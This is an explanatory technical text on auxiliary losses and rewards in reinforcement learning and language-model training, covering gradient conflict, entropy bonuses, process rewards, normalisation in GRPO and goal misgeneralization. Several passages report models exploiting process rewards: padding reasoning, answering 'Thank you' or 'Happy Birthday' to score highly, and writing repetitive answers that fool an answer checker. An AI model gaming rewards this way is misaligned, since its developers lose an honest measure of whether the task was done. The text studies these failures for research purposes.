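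One remedy is to give the model's accuracy more weight where the agent needs it most. Lambert and colleagues weighted each training example less the farther it was from an expert's path, which helped when data were scarce. But a model is less useful when the designer already knows the best path. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) instead trains the model and policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the task return. The policy then learns to avoid states where the model's predictions look unrealistic. This method performed about as well as earlier ones, and better on some tasks where exploration was hard.

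*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) still describes the best way to train a model as an unresolved question. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) adds that objective mismatch is often tolerable while an agent stays on one task but becomes critical when the environment changes.

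### Two parameters pulled apart

Balancing the sizes of two losses doesn't help if their gradients point in opposing directions. Take a network with two shared parameters, x and y, that both start at 0, and the losses

L_task = (x − 1)² + (y − 1)²

L_aux = (x + 4)² + (y − 1)²

Both losses are lowest at y = 1, but the task loss is lowest at x = 1 and the auxiliary loss at x = −4. At the start, the gradients are (−2, −2) for the task and (8, −2) for the auxiliary loss. Their inner product is −16 + 4 = −12, and the task gradient's squared length is 8. By the first section's formula, a small gradient descent step on the combined loss raises the task loss if λ exceeds 8/12, or about 0.67. The table shows the result of one step of size 0.1 at λ = 1.

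| Gradient used | New x and y | Task loss | Auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0, 0 | 2.00 | 17.00 |
| Task only | 0.2, 0.2 | 1.28 | 18.28 |
| Sum of both | −0.6, 0.4 | 2.92 | 11.92 |
| Sum, with projection | −0.3, 0.7 | 1.78 | 13.78 |
| Sum, with projection and cap | 0, 0.4 | 1.36 | 16.36 |

More training on the sum doesn't help. It settles at x = −1.5 and y = 1, where the task loss is 6.25.

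Du and colleagues use the auxiliary gradient only when its cosine with the task gradient is positive, meaning they are less than 90 degrees apart. In this example, they would discard the auxiliary gradient and take the task-only step. They prove that a version of the rule reaches a local minimum of the task loss if the steps are small enough, though it may take longer than training on the task alone.

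Projection keeps part of the auxiliary gradient. When the two conflict, it replaces g_aux with

g_aux − (g_aux · g_task / |g_task|²) g_task

which removes the part that opposes the task. Here (8, −2) becomes (5, −5), at a right angle to the task gradient. For a very small step this remainder does no harm, but at a step size of 0.1 it cancels part of the task's improvement. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) therefore also caps the projected gradient at the length of the task gradient.

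The cap matters most near the end of training. At x = 1 and y = 1.01, the task is almost solved, the task gradient is (0, 0.02), and the auxiliary gradient is (10, 0.02). The gradients don't conflict, so projection changes nothing. Without the cap, the next step moves x from 1 to 0 and raises the task loss from 0.0001 to about 1.

### Tests with imperfect teachers

Du and colleagues tested their cosine rule with an auxiliary loss for imitating a trained teacher agent. In 1,000 small grid worlds, the teacher had learned to fetch prizes worth 5 and 10. The researchers then removed the larger prizes, so the teacher's advice was right in some places and wrong in others. After 10,000 training steps, agents that learned from the reward alone earned slightly more than 1. Agents that also used the imitation loss earned about 1 without the rule and about 3 with it. When the teacher was perfect, however,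 adding the loss without the rule worked better, because noise in the gradients made good advice look harmful.

In an experiment on the Atari game Breakout, the teacher was an agent that had stopped training early. An agent trained on both the score and an imitation loss learned quickly but levelled off well below an agent trained on the score alone. This result fits the definition of dominance better than the image losses do, although an imitation loss acts directly on the agent's choice of actions, not only on its features. With the cosine rule, the agent learned just as quickly at first and kept improving after the rule had switched the teacher off.

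In *CORD*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in language-model agents. Their auxiliary loss trained the agent to imitate a copy of itself that could also read advice. The table gives success rates for one of their three training recipes on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 71.3% | 59.2% |
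| Imitation loss added | 65.0% | 64.8% |
| Imitation loss added, with projection | 80.9% | 64.5% |

The same loss hurt performance on one set of tasks and helped on the other, and projection made a difference only on the set where the loss had hurt. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may explain part of the differences.

Another of their tests shows that a small weight λ doesn't always keep an auxiliary loss subordinate. They reversed the roles, leaving the imitation gradient intact and removing the component of the task gradient parallel to it. With λ at only 0.001, success on WebShop fell to 38.9 per cent, compared with 55.8 per cent when the two gradients were simply added. λ doesn't affect how much of the task gradient the projection removes, because that depends on the angle between the two gradients.

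### How much conflict is too much

Several recent papers count how often gradients conflict. Yu and colleagues found conflict in 48.2 per cent of updates in one WebShop run. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) trains a robot policy with an extra loss on where it directs its attention, and projection took effect in 11,152 of 20,000 steps. *AcrossVAM2.0* (2026), which concerns a video generator rather than an agent, reports conflict in 41 to 58 per cent of late updates, with an average cosine close to zero.

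Two unrelated gradients will conflict about half the time, because their cosine is as likely to be negative as positive, so a conflict rate near 50 per cent doesn't show that the auxiliary task opposes the main one. The effect on training is better evidence. Without projection, the total loss in the robot study fell at first, then rose sharply, and training never became stable again.

### Stopping the gradient

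A designer can also block the auxiliary gradient before it reaches the shared layers. The auxiliary loss then trains only its own output layers, called its head, which take the shared features as input. This protects the policy completely, but it also removes the usual benefit of an auxiliary loss, which is to improve the shared features.

An, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Wiring Matters*, avoid this problem by feeding the head's intermediate results back into the part of the network that chooses actions. Their robot policy learns by imitating demonstrations, not from rewards, and the head predicts where the gripper will next touch something. The policy succeeded in 93.1 per cent of simulated tasks without the head, 85.5 per cent when the head's gradient reached the shared layers, and 96.2 per cent when the gradient was blocked and the results were fed back.

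The damage depended on the type of task. Success fell from 90.6 to 62.0 per cent in tasks where the robot had to work out from the instruction which goal to pursue, but rose from 98 to 100 per cent in tasks that tested it on different objects. An and colleagues conclude that the extra loss eroded the model's understanding of language, acquired in earlier training on text and images. They ran each version only once, and the version with the unblocked gradient came from a preliminary setup, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

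### Choosing what to predict

These remedies all take the auxiliary task as given. *Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning* (2019) instead trains a second network to generate extra image labels that help the main network classify. This resembles the methods in the previous section that adjust a bonus by its effect on the task return. The cosine between the gradients of the main and auxiliary losses stayed above zero throughout training. Du and colleagues point out that a cosine of 1 wouldn't be ideal, because the auxiliary loss would then have the same effect as a larger step size.

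In *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) chose the auxiliary task's content by hand. Their agent predicts a short text describing its position, goal, current subgoal, whether its last action helped, and what it is carrying. They tested it on 60 grid-world tasks with a single reward at the end. The auxiliary loss, at a weight of 1, improved results on all 15 tasks of medium difficulty. It made little difference on the easiest tasks, which agents could solve without it, or on the hardest, which they could not solve with or without it.

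Performance depended heavily on what the agent predicted. On one medium task, an agent that predicted only its goal and subgoal earned about 0.1, not much better than an agent with no auxiliary loss, while one that predicted only its position and the effect of its last action did well. On another task, predicting everything gave a lower average than predicting a well-chosen part. The correct descriptions came from the simulator's hidden state, which a designer may not have outside a simulation.

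### The entropy bonus

An entropy bonus encourages an agent to spread its choices over many actions, which gives its policy a high entropy, H. A3C and similar agents add H to the training loss at the states they visit. This makes their choices more random there but gives them no reason to seek out particular states, so it works much like an auxiliary loss. Maximum-entropy methods, such as Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), make it part of the return:

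J = E[Σ γᵗ(rₜ + αHₜ)]

Here the entropy is an auxiliary reward with weight α. The agent can increase its total reward by giving up some task reward to reach states where acting randomly reduces task reward only slightly.

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which each action is a number between −1 and 1. In the first state, negative actions lead to a good state and the others to a bad one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn 1 and all others lose 20. In the bad state, every action loses 1.

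An agent that chooses evenly from a range of width w has an entropy of ln w. In the good state it has to stay within a range of 0.2, while in the bad state it can use the full range of 2. At α = 1 the two states are worth

good: 1 + ln 0.2 = −0.61

bad: −1 + ln 2 = −0.31

The agent therefore prefers a certain loss. SAC learned to choose the bad state, while PPO, without an entropy bonus, chose the good one. The preference reverses when α is below 2/ln 10, or about 0.87.

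Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for any task with continuous actions, one can add states that make the maximum-entropy agent's best policy as bad as the worst possible one without changing the task's best policy. Like the converse of the 1999 shaping theorem, this result rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

Their experiments suggest that it occurs where control has to be precise. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and walking with a four-legged robot. When the vehicle was about to leave its path at one point, SAC's value estimates favoured an action that took it farther off, because the states beyond allowed more randomness. Value estimates trained on the same experience but without entropy favoured steering back. SAC did much better than PPO on three other tasks, including one that required getting around a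 wall that PPO kept running into.

SAC and PPO differ in more than entropy, so a modified SAC provides a better test of entropy's effect. It learned one set of values with entropy and another without, and used the set without entropy wherever the two differed widely. This largely corrected its behaviour with both the vehicle and the quadrotor. Adjusting α automatically, with the same value for every state, helped on some of the precise tasks but still left SAC behind PPO. Zhang and colleagues don't offer the modified SAC as a practical algorithm, because comparing the two sets of values becomes unrealistic in many dimensions and turning entropy down can remove its benefits for exploration.

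## Step-by-step rewards for language-model agents

A language model that repairs software or edits a film may work for dozens of turns before anyone can judge the result. Developers therefore reward individual turns as well as the final result, much as the Lego-stacking arm was rewarded for grasping. Some models trained this way collected the per-turn rewards without finishing the task.

### How a language model learns from rewards

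*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far. An action is the next token (a word or part of a word), which is added to the text to form the new state. The model is the policy. The reward is usually zero until the response is complete, and the discount factor γ is usually 1 because every response ends. When the model acts as an agent, the state also includes the results of its tool calls.

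Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and attempt i, with reward rᵢ, gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean)/(group standard deviation)

Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one of eight attempts succeeds and earns a reward of 1, its advantage is 2.65 and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero.

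GRPO needs less compute than older methods because it uses the group's average instead of training a separate value network. But its credit assignment is coarse, because all tokens in an attempt share one advantage. If a 60-turn attempt ends well, training also reinforces the mistakes made along the way.

Process rewards usually come from a large language model acting as a judge or from a process reward model, a network trained on labelled steps to judge new ones. People can label the steps, or a program can generate many continuations from each step and count how often the result is correct. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which the automatic labels were often worse than the human ones.

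Simple rules can supply other auxiliary rewards, such as those for following a required format, staying under a length limit or making a valid tool call.

### The film editor that kept looking

In the trailer-editing experiment from the first section, a process reward helped on one kind of task and hurt on the others. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, on 716 tasks from 43 films and tested it on 81 tasks from six other films. The tasks followed four stages of a human editor's work: choosing shots, ordering them, trimming them into a rough cut, and adding sound and transitions for a fine cut. The model had up to 100 turns per attempt.

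The outcome reward lay between 0 and 1. For choosing and ordering shots, it measured agreement with the released trailer. For fine cuts it came entirely from a judge model, and for rough cuts partly from one. A different model supplied the process reward. It gave a turn +1 for finding relevant new information, verifying a correction or clearly advancing the edit, 0 for routine file operations, and −1 for errors or needless repetition. Each turn's advantage was then

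A = A_outcome + λ × A_process

where A_process compares the turn's score with those of the other attempts at the same turn number.

| | Untrained | Outcome reward only | λ fixed at 0.5 | λ decayed to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing shots | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Ordering shots | 0.303 | 0.500 | about 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Rough cut | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Fine cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
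| All tasks | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Turns per attempt | 41.7 | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Tool calls per attempt | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Attempts that ran out of budget | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the model became worse at choosing shots than it had been before training. It scored 0.482, about the same as selecting every available shot (0.478). The process reward had encouraged the model to look at more images (144 per attempt, compared with 84 for the outcome-only model) and write longer reasoning. These habits sound useful, but the model also used 70 to 85 turns on every type of task, including those the outcome-only model finished in 32 to 38. The fixed weight beat outcome-only training only on fine cuts, which took even the outcome-only model 65 turns.

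The process advantages at each turn number average to zero across the group, so extra turns did not earn anything by themselves. But these advantages could still discourage the model from finishing. Suppose eight attempts reach turn 30. Seven look at another useful shot and score +1, while the eighth writes its final selection to a file, which the judge scores 0 as a routine file operation. The eighth attempt's process advantage is then −2.47, which subtracts 1.24 at λ = 0.5. Even if that attempt produced a better edit than most and has an outcome advantage of 1, training would make its final step less likely.

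Zhao and colleagues don't report the scores of final turns, so this is only one possible explanation. They suggest more generally that the model came to overuse inspection and reflection until it ran out of turns.

The last column of the table shows their remedy. They kept λ at 0.5 up to update 20 and then reduced it according to

λ = 0.5 × (1 − (u − 20)/10)³

where u is the number of the update. The weight was 0.36 at update 21, 0.06 at update 25 and zero from update 30, so the outcome reward alone guided the last 20 updates. This version scored highest overall. Almost all of its lead over outcome-only training came from fine cuts, since the two averaged 0.568 and 0.559 on the other three types.

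Some of the model's habits remained after the weight on the process reward had decayed to zero. Twenty updates later, the model still made nearly twice as many tool calls as the outcome-only model and ran out of budget more often.

Zhao and colleagues also chose updates 20 to 30 for the decay only after seeing the outcome reward fall in the fixed-weight run. A designer with a new task wouldn't know when to start the decay. EIPO, the constrained method from the section on exploration bonuses, instead adjusts the balance whenever the task return falls short, but it needs a second policy for comparison.

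The researchers trained each version only once and tested it four times. Repeated testing reduces chance variation in the test results but not in training. The difference between 0.413 and 0.447 could therefore be partly chance, but the rise in unfinished attempts under the fixed weight is much harder to explain by chance.

### Adding up step rewards or taking the lowest

Most reinforcement learning credits a step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that this sum is the main reason models learn to exploit process rewards. Their method, PURE, credits the step with the lowest of those rewards instead.

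Suppose a model answers a maths problem in four steps and makes a mistake in the third. The table shows the process reward for each step and the credit it gets under each method, without discounting.

| Step | Process reward | Credit by sum | Credit by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the problem | 0.8 | 1.7 | −0.5 |
| Plan the solution | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Calculate, with a mistake | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
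| State the answer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

When the step scores are summed, every step gets positive credit, including the mistake. The model can also earn more by planning for longer. Three more planning steps at 0.8 each would raise the total from 1.7 to 4.1, and six planning steps with no calculation would earn 4.8. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls this a structural bias, because a few high-scoring steps can make up for a wrong one.

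When a response's value is the minimum of its step scores, each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score. Later steps get zero because they can't change the minimum. Three more planning steps would leave the response's value at −0.5, so the agent no longer gains by padding its response.

PURE approximates the minimum by multiplying each step's reward r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), then summing as usual. The experiments use T = 0.1, which gives the mistake above more than 99.9 per cent of the total weight. The rest of the training software can stay the same.

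Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a set of reasoning steps that people had labelled as right or wrong. They then used it to train three small language models on about 8,000 maths problems. When they assigned credit by summing the rewards for reasoning steps, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, its average score on five benchmarks was about 30, compared with 39.5 before any training. Summing the rewards taught the model to write out its thinking without solving the problem.

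With minimum credit, the same model scored 49.3 when trained on process rewards alone, compared with 48.3 on outcome rewards alone. On one benchmark, versions trained with process rewards matched the outcome-only version's accuracy in about 30 per cent as many training steps. But these figures come from the best version saved during each run, so they leave out what happened later.

When a model was trained on process rewards alone, its process reward rose at step 270 while its rate of correct answers dropped sharply. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a failure in which a model replies with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model scores such a reply highly because it reads from left to right and cannot take into account that no solution will follow.

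Taking the minimum step score can't prevent this, because it creates an incentive to leave out difficult steps. For example, a friendly greeting scored 0.8 earns a higher reward than a correct solution whose lowest-scored step gets 0.6.

A third failure came from the average reward that the method subtracts to calculate advantages. When the researchers subtracted an average reward for each step, responses with more steps had more subtracted in total, so the model learned to put its whole answer into one very long step. This defeated the purpose of judging steps separately. Averaging over tokens instead of steps removed the bias.

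The most effective remedy was to check the final answers to a tenth of the problems and reward the correct ones. Training then stayed stable, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 53.3 across five benchmarks. Nearly all of its lead came from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 while both other versions scored 60. On the other four, all three versions averaged between 45 and 46. But this remedy also did best on the two other language models, by two to four points, so the benefit isn't confined to one chance result.

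*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) later used PURE to train Qwen2.5-7B with two different process reward models. Qwen2.5-7B learned to exploit both before training was complete.

### Weights that normalisation cancels

A small weight on a format reward can have no effect on how strongly GRPO applies it. The reward that DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning model of early 2025, illustrates the problem. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, this reward was

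r = r_accuracy + λ × r_format

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a hard problem. All four answers are wrong, but one follows the required format. If the format reward has weight λ = 0.1, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.1. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so the formatted attempt gets an advantage of 1.73. At λ = 0.001 it still gets 1.73, because the smaller weight shrinks its difference from the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor. One correct answer among three wrong ones would have received the same advantage.

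If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the 0.1 weight on the format reward keeps the effect of format modest. With rewards of 0, 0, 0.1 and 1, the wrong answer in the correct format gets a normalized advantage of −0.42, and the other two wrong answers get −0.65.

An auxiliary reward is therefore most likely to dominate the update on hard tasks. If the model solves a task 5 per cent of the time, all attempts fail in 66 per cent of groups of eight. *SpeechGym*, the voice-agent environment from the first section, deliberately uses the auxiliary reward to learn from failed attempts. That works as long as successful tool calls tend to lead to finished tasks. But if the reward is 1 for finishing and 0.1 for each successful call, ten successful calls earn as much as finishing the task, even if they achieve nothing.

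Liu and colleagues propose normalising each reward separately, then multiplying by the weights and adding the results. Their method, GDPO, gives the lone formatted attempt λ × 1.73 from the format reward and nothing from the accuracy reward. A smaller λ therefore makes the format count for less relative to accuracy across the batch. (GDPO rescales the advantages of the whole batch afterwards, but this affects every attempt alike.)

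Normalising each reward separately also preserves distinctions that GRPO loses. Suppose one of two attempts earns nothing and the other earns two rewards of 1. The better attempt gets an advantage of 0.71 under GRPO, the same as if it had earned only one of the rewards. Under GDPO it gets 0.71 for each reward, or 1.41 in total, before the final rescaling.

But switching from GRPO to GDPO also changes the balance between rewards. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment, the reward for correct calls ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. If attempts differ over the full range of both, the correctness reward varies six times as much, so it has about six times the influence under GRPO. GDPO gives the two rewards equal influence, so switching without changing the weights makes the format reward about six times as strong relative to correctness.

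This did no harm in their test. With GDPO, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy and used the correct format 80.7 per cent of the time, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. A third version subtracted the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which also stops the weight from cancelling. With that version, the model learned to make correct calls about as well as with GRPO but never learned the format.

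These models can also learn a format much more easily than the task. With GRPO, correct formatting rose from 4.7 to 76.3 per cent, while accuracy on tasks that take several turns rose only from 0.1 to 2.0 per cent. The model earned most of the format reward while failing almost all of those tasks, but this is not dominance, because it had solved almost none of them before training either.

### Short answers and correct ones

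Length rewards compete with accuracy more directly, since hard problems often need long answers. Liu and colleagues gave models a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. One model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy fell. Accuracy later recovered, and it recovered more strongly when the model was trained with GDPO than with GRPO.

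Before this training, a larger model with seven billion parameters solved 55.4 per cent of problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition. Afterwards it solved 50.2 per cent with GRPO and 53.1 per cent with GDPO. The share of its answers over the limit fell from 85.6 per cent to 2.1 per cent with GRPO and 0.2 per cent with GDPO.

Lowering the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the answers were too long. The model clearly began to write longer answers again only at 0.25. A rough calculation shows why the weight may have to be so low. Suppose the model can either write freely, getting 55 per cent right and keeping 14 per cent within the limit, or keep every answer short and get 30 per cent right. Writing short answers loses 0.25 in accuracy and gains 0.86λ in length reward, where λ is the weight, so it gives a higher total reward whenever λ is above 0.29.

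Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only to correct answers. If all the short answers in the free-writing case are correct, that policy now earns 0.55 + 0.14λ, while always writing short answers earns 0.30 + 0.30λ. The second policy earns more only when the weight λ is above about 1.6. A wrong answer earns nothing, so it can't score more than a correct one at any weight.

This condition raised AIME accuracy to 53.3 per cent with GRPO and 57.7 per cent with GDPO. It also raised the share of answers over the limit, to 29.2 and 12.3 per cent respectively, but both shares were far lower than before training. With the condition in place, lowering the weight steadily lengthened the answers.

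The drop in AIME accuracy looks like dominance by the length reward, but the experiment can't confirm it because it included no model trained on accuracy alone. Training also cut off every response at 8,000 tokens, while the test allowed 32,000. That cut-off might have lowered accuracy on problems that need long responses even without a length reward.

### Rewards for milestones

Another option is to reward only a few recognisable stages of a task. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) does this for agents that operate phone apps. Its method, ADMIRE, starts with an empty memory, then generates and revises milestones during training. When a step is similar enough to a stored milestone, the agent gets credit for reaching it. The settings include a starting weight for the milestone reward, a decay factor and a weight for format.

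Milestones can limit the total reward an agent collects for intermediate steps. If a task has five milestones, each worth 0.1 and given only once, an agent can earn at most 0.5 from them, however long it continues. A reward of 0.1 per turn could add up to 10 over 100 turns. The designer still has to ensure that each milestone marks real progress. If opening the right screen counts as a milestone, an agent can collect that reward and stop without doing the task.

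If the list of milestones changes during training, rewards for older and newer attempts also can't be compared, because they were scored against different lists. GRPO compares attempts only within a group, so it avoids this problem as long as the whole group is scored against the same list. Even then, reward totals from different stages of training would not show whether the agent had improved.

### Whether the outcome reward is enough

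Researchers disagree about whether language-model agents need process rewards. Zhao and colleagues' results on fine cuts are good evidence that process rewards can help on long tasks. A judge rated 17 per cent of the untrained model's turns on fine cuts as good and 36 per cent as bad, compared with 55 and 9 per cent for choosing shots. An outcome reward treats good and bad turns alike, so it should help least where they are most mixed, and the model did improve least on fine cuts when trained on outcome rewards alone. But the evidence covers only four types of task, and the model that judged the turns had also supplied the process reward.

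Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give another reason to look at the steps. Both a valid derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning can pass a check on the final answer, so training may reinforce both. Cheng and colleagues saw an outcome check fail in a related way when they doubled the process rewards in their mixed training. The model began to produce long, repetitive responses that the answer checker marked correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

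DeepSeek's experience counts against step-by-step rewards. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the developers of DeepSeek-R1 didn't use a process reward model because maths and code already have answers that a program can check, and because they thought such a model would give the policy another target to exploit. Cheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. The argument against these models is strongest for tasks with a reliable checker, which a fine cut doesn't have.

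*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) shows that outcome-only training already distinguishes between some steps. Attempts at the same task often begin with the same words. Suppose three of six attempts share an opening and receive rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while the other three each receive 0.5. The whole group averages 0.42, but the attempts with the shared opening average 0.33, so the combined GRPO update from those three attempts makes that opening less likely.

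In effect, the opening receives a process reward equal to the average outcome of the attempts that contain it. Sullivan and Koller prove that this holds for every shared opening, assuming that all tokens count equally and that the model uses each batch for only one update. In their training runs on maths problems, which used groups of six attempts, all but 12 of 6,700 groups had some attempts that shared an opening others lacked. The shared parts grew longer during training.

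The example also shows a weakness. Training makes the shared opening less likely, even though the best of the six attempts began with it. Three attempts contain the opening, so the combined update is three times as large as it would be for a single attempt. Sullivan and Koller divide each token's update by the number of attempts that share it. Their version beat ordinary GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons and reached its best validation accuracy in less than half as many steps.

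Their theorem doesn't make an explicit process reward redundant. The hidden process reward is an average of outcomes, so it adds no information to them, whereas a judge can detect that the agent misread a film clip on a particular turn. The hidden reward also covers only the parts that attempts share. When an agent works over dozens of turns, two attempts probably diverge early. After that, every token in an attempt again gets the same advantage.

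In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) make the strongest experimental case for outcome rewards. They trained Qwen3-14B on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. The model's success rate on the standard test rose from 32.4 to 83.2 per cent, and in February 2026 the model reached the top of the public leaderboard.

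Pu and colleagues argue that earlier outcome-only training failed on hard tasks because the groups were too small. If attempts succeed independently with probability p, a group of n contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a task with a 5 per cent success rate, the chance of at least one success is 34 per cent with eight attempts and 81 per cent with 32. The study used 32. Reducing the group to eight lowered the final success rate by 16.4 percentage points, although that run also had only a quarter as many attempts to learn from. Leaving out the hardest tasks, which some earlier researchers had found harmful, lowered it by 6.0 points.

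Two other parts of the method, updating only once per batch and penalizing drift from the original model, kept the model from changing in unintended ways. Performance fell by 17.4 points with two updates per batch and by 7.0 points without the penalty. Outcome-only training can therefore do poorly because of how the training works, so a poor result does not by itself show that the reward is too sparse. Each comparison used one run per version.

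The same approach raised a smaller model's success rate at repairing real software from 31.3 to 47.9 per cent. In that experiment, attempts that produced no usable repair received −0.2 instead of 0. This penalty encourages the model to deliver something, which the film-editing agent with the fixed process reward often failed to do.

These results are more compatible with Zhao and colleagues' than the two conclusions suggest. Pu and colleagues' training on AppWorld used about 259,000 attempts. The film editor's training was set up for 6,400, in groups of eight, so a process reward may have made up for the small amount of experience. But Pu and colleagues' large groups solved a problem that the film editor hardly had. AppWorld's reward was all or nothing, so many smaller groups would have tied at zero. The film editor's fine cuts had graded scores, which rarely tie, and the difficulty there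 seems to have been telling good turns from bad ones within an attempt.

Finer feedback also doesn't guarantee better learning. Zhao and colleagues trained the editor without rewards too, by having it imitate a copy of itself that was given extra information, which provided a target for every token. When the copy was given reference answers, the editor scored 0.277, about the same as without training. When the copy was given another model's suggestions for each turn, the editor's score fell to 0.044.

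Pu and colleagues tried only one denser reward. They replaced the all-or-nothing score with the share of tests passed, which lowered success by 1.8 points. That share still measures only the finished result. Neither team examined whether a judge's scores for single turns would still help if the model could make 32 attempts at each task.

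## Subgoals and habits that persist where they were never rewarded

The film-editing agent in the previous section still made far more tool calls than a model trained on outcomes alone, even after the weight on its process reward had decayed to zero. Earlier in training, a reward had encouraged those calls on the same kind of task. Some agents also carry a habit into situations where no reward ever favoured it. The rewards available in those situations can't explain the habit, which depends instead on how the agent generalises, that is, how a policy learned in some situations behaves in others.

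### Keys that open nothing

The first section described the agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that was rewarded only for opening chests but kept collecting keys it didn't need. Langosco, Koch and colleagues built this test from a video game with randomly generated mazes. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the ratio was reversed in the test mazes, so half the keys there were useless.

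The agent even went after keys it already had. The game displays the collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach those pictures while chests remained unopened.

The training reward could not have prevented this. In a maze with more chests than keys, every key has a chest, so the rules "collect every key" and "collect a key if there is still a chest for it" lead to the same actions and earn the same reward. The agent's value estimates were also learned without any examples of worthless keys. If opening a chest gives a reward of 1 and the agent reaches it 10 steps after picking up a key, the key is worth about 0.90 at γ = 0.99. Langosco and colleagues suggest that key collecting may also have been easier to learn because keys are a less sparse goal than opened chests.

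*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt the test with exact numbers and compared two goals, one that rewards only chests and one that also rewards keys. Mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests barely distinguish the two goals, because an agent that values keys for their own sake collects them a little too early but still goes on to open chests. The goals are mostly distinguishable in mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests. The table shows the difference for an agent that collects every key before opening its last chest, assuming that each useless key adds 5 steps and that γ = 0.99.

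| | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |
|---|---|---|
| Chests the agent can open | 3 | 3 |
| Useless keys | 0 | 7 |
| Delay before the last chest | none | 35 steps |
| Value of the last chest, compared with no delay | 1.00 | 0.70 |

### Running past the coin

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. In a maze experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow line, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had learned the colour more than the shape.

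The coin agent can't be well described as maximising a single substitute for the designer's reward, because its policy didn't match its value estimates. Those estimates were highest when it stood against the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no clear difference to them. But when the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it kept running right all 114 times it got there.

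Experiments are therefore needed to determine which feature an agent learns to pursue. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They identify salient features as a driver of the agents' behavior in those environments, which is at least compatible with the choice of the yellow gem.

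### Goblins

A habit can similarly spread from one use of a language model to another. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how ChatGPT began to put goblins and other creatures into its metaphors.

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, which didn't look alarming at the time.

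The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that the words clustered in answers given with "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy came with an instruction to be playful and enthusiastic. Its answers made up 2.5 per cent of all answers but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per answer as the rest of ChatGPT's output.

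The instruction was only part of the cause, because OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward for matching the Nerdy personality. An audit compared outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, this reward gave higher scores to the outputs that contained them. So far, this is an ordinary case of an auxiliary reward, in which the designers wanted a playful style and unknowingly rewarded mentions of creatures as well.

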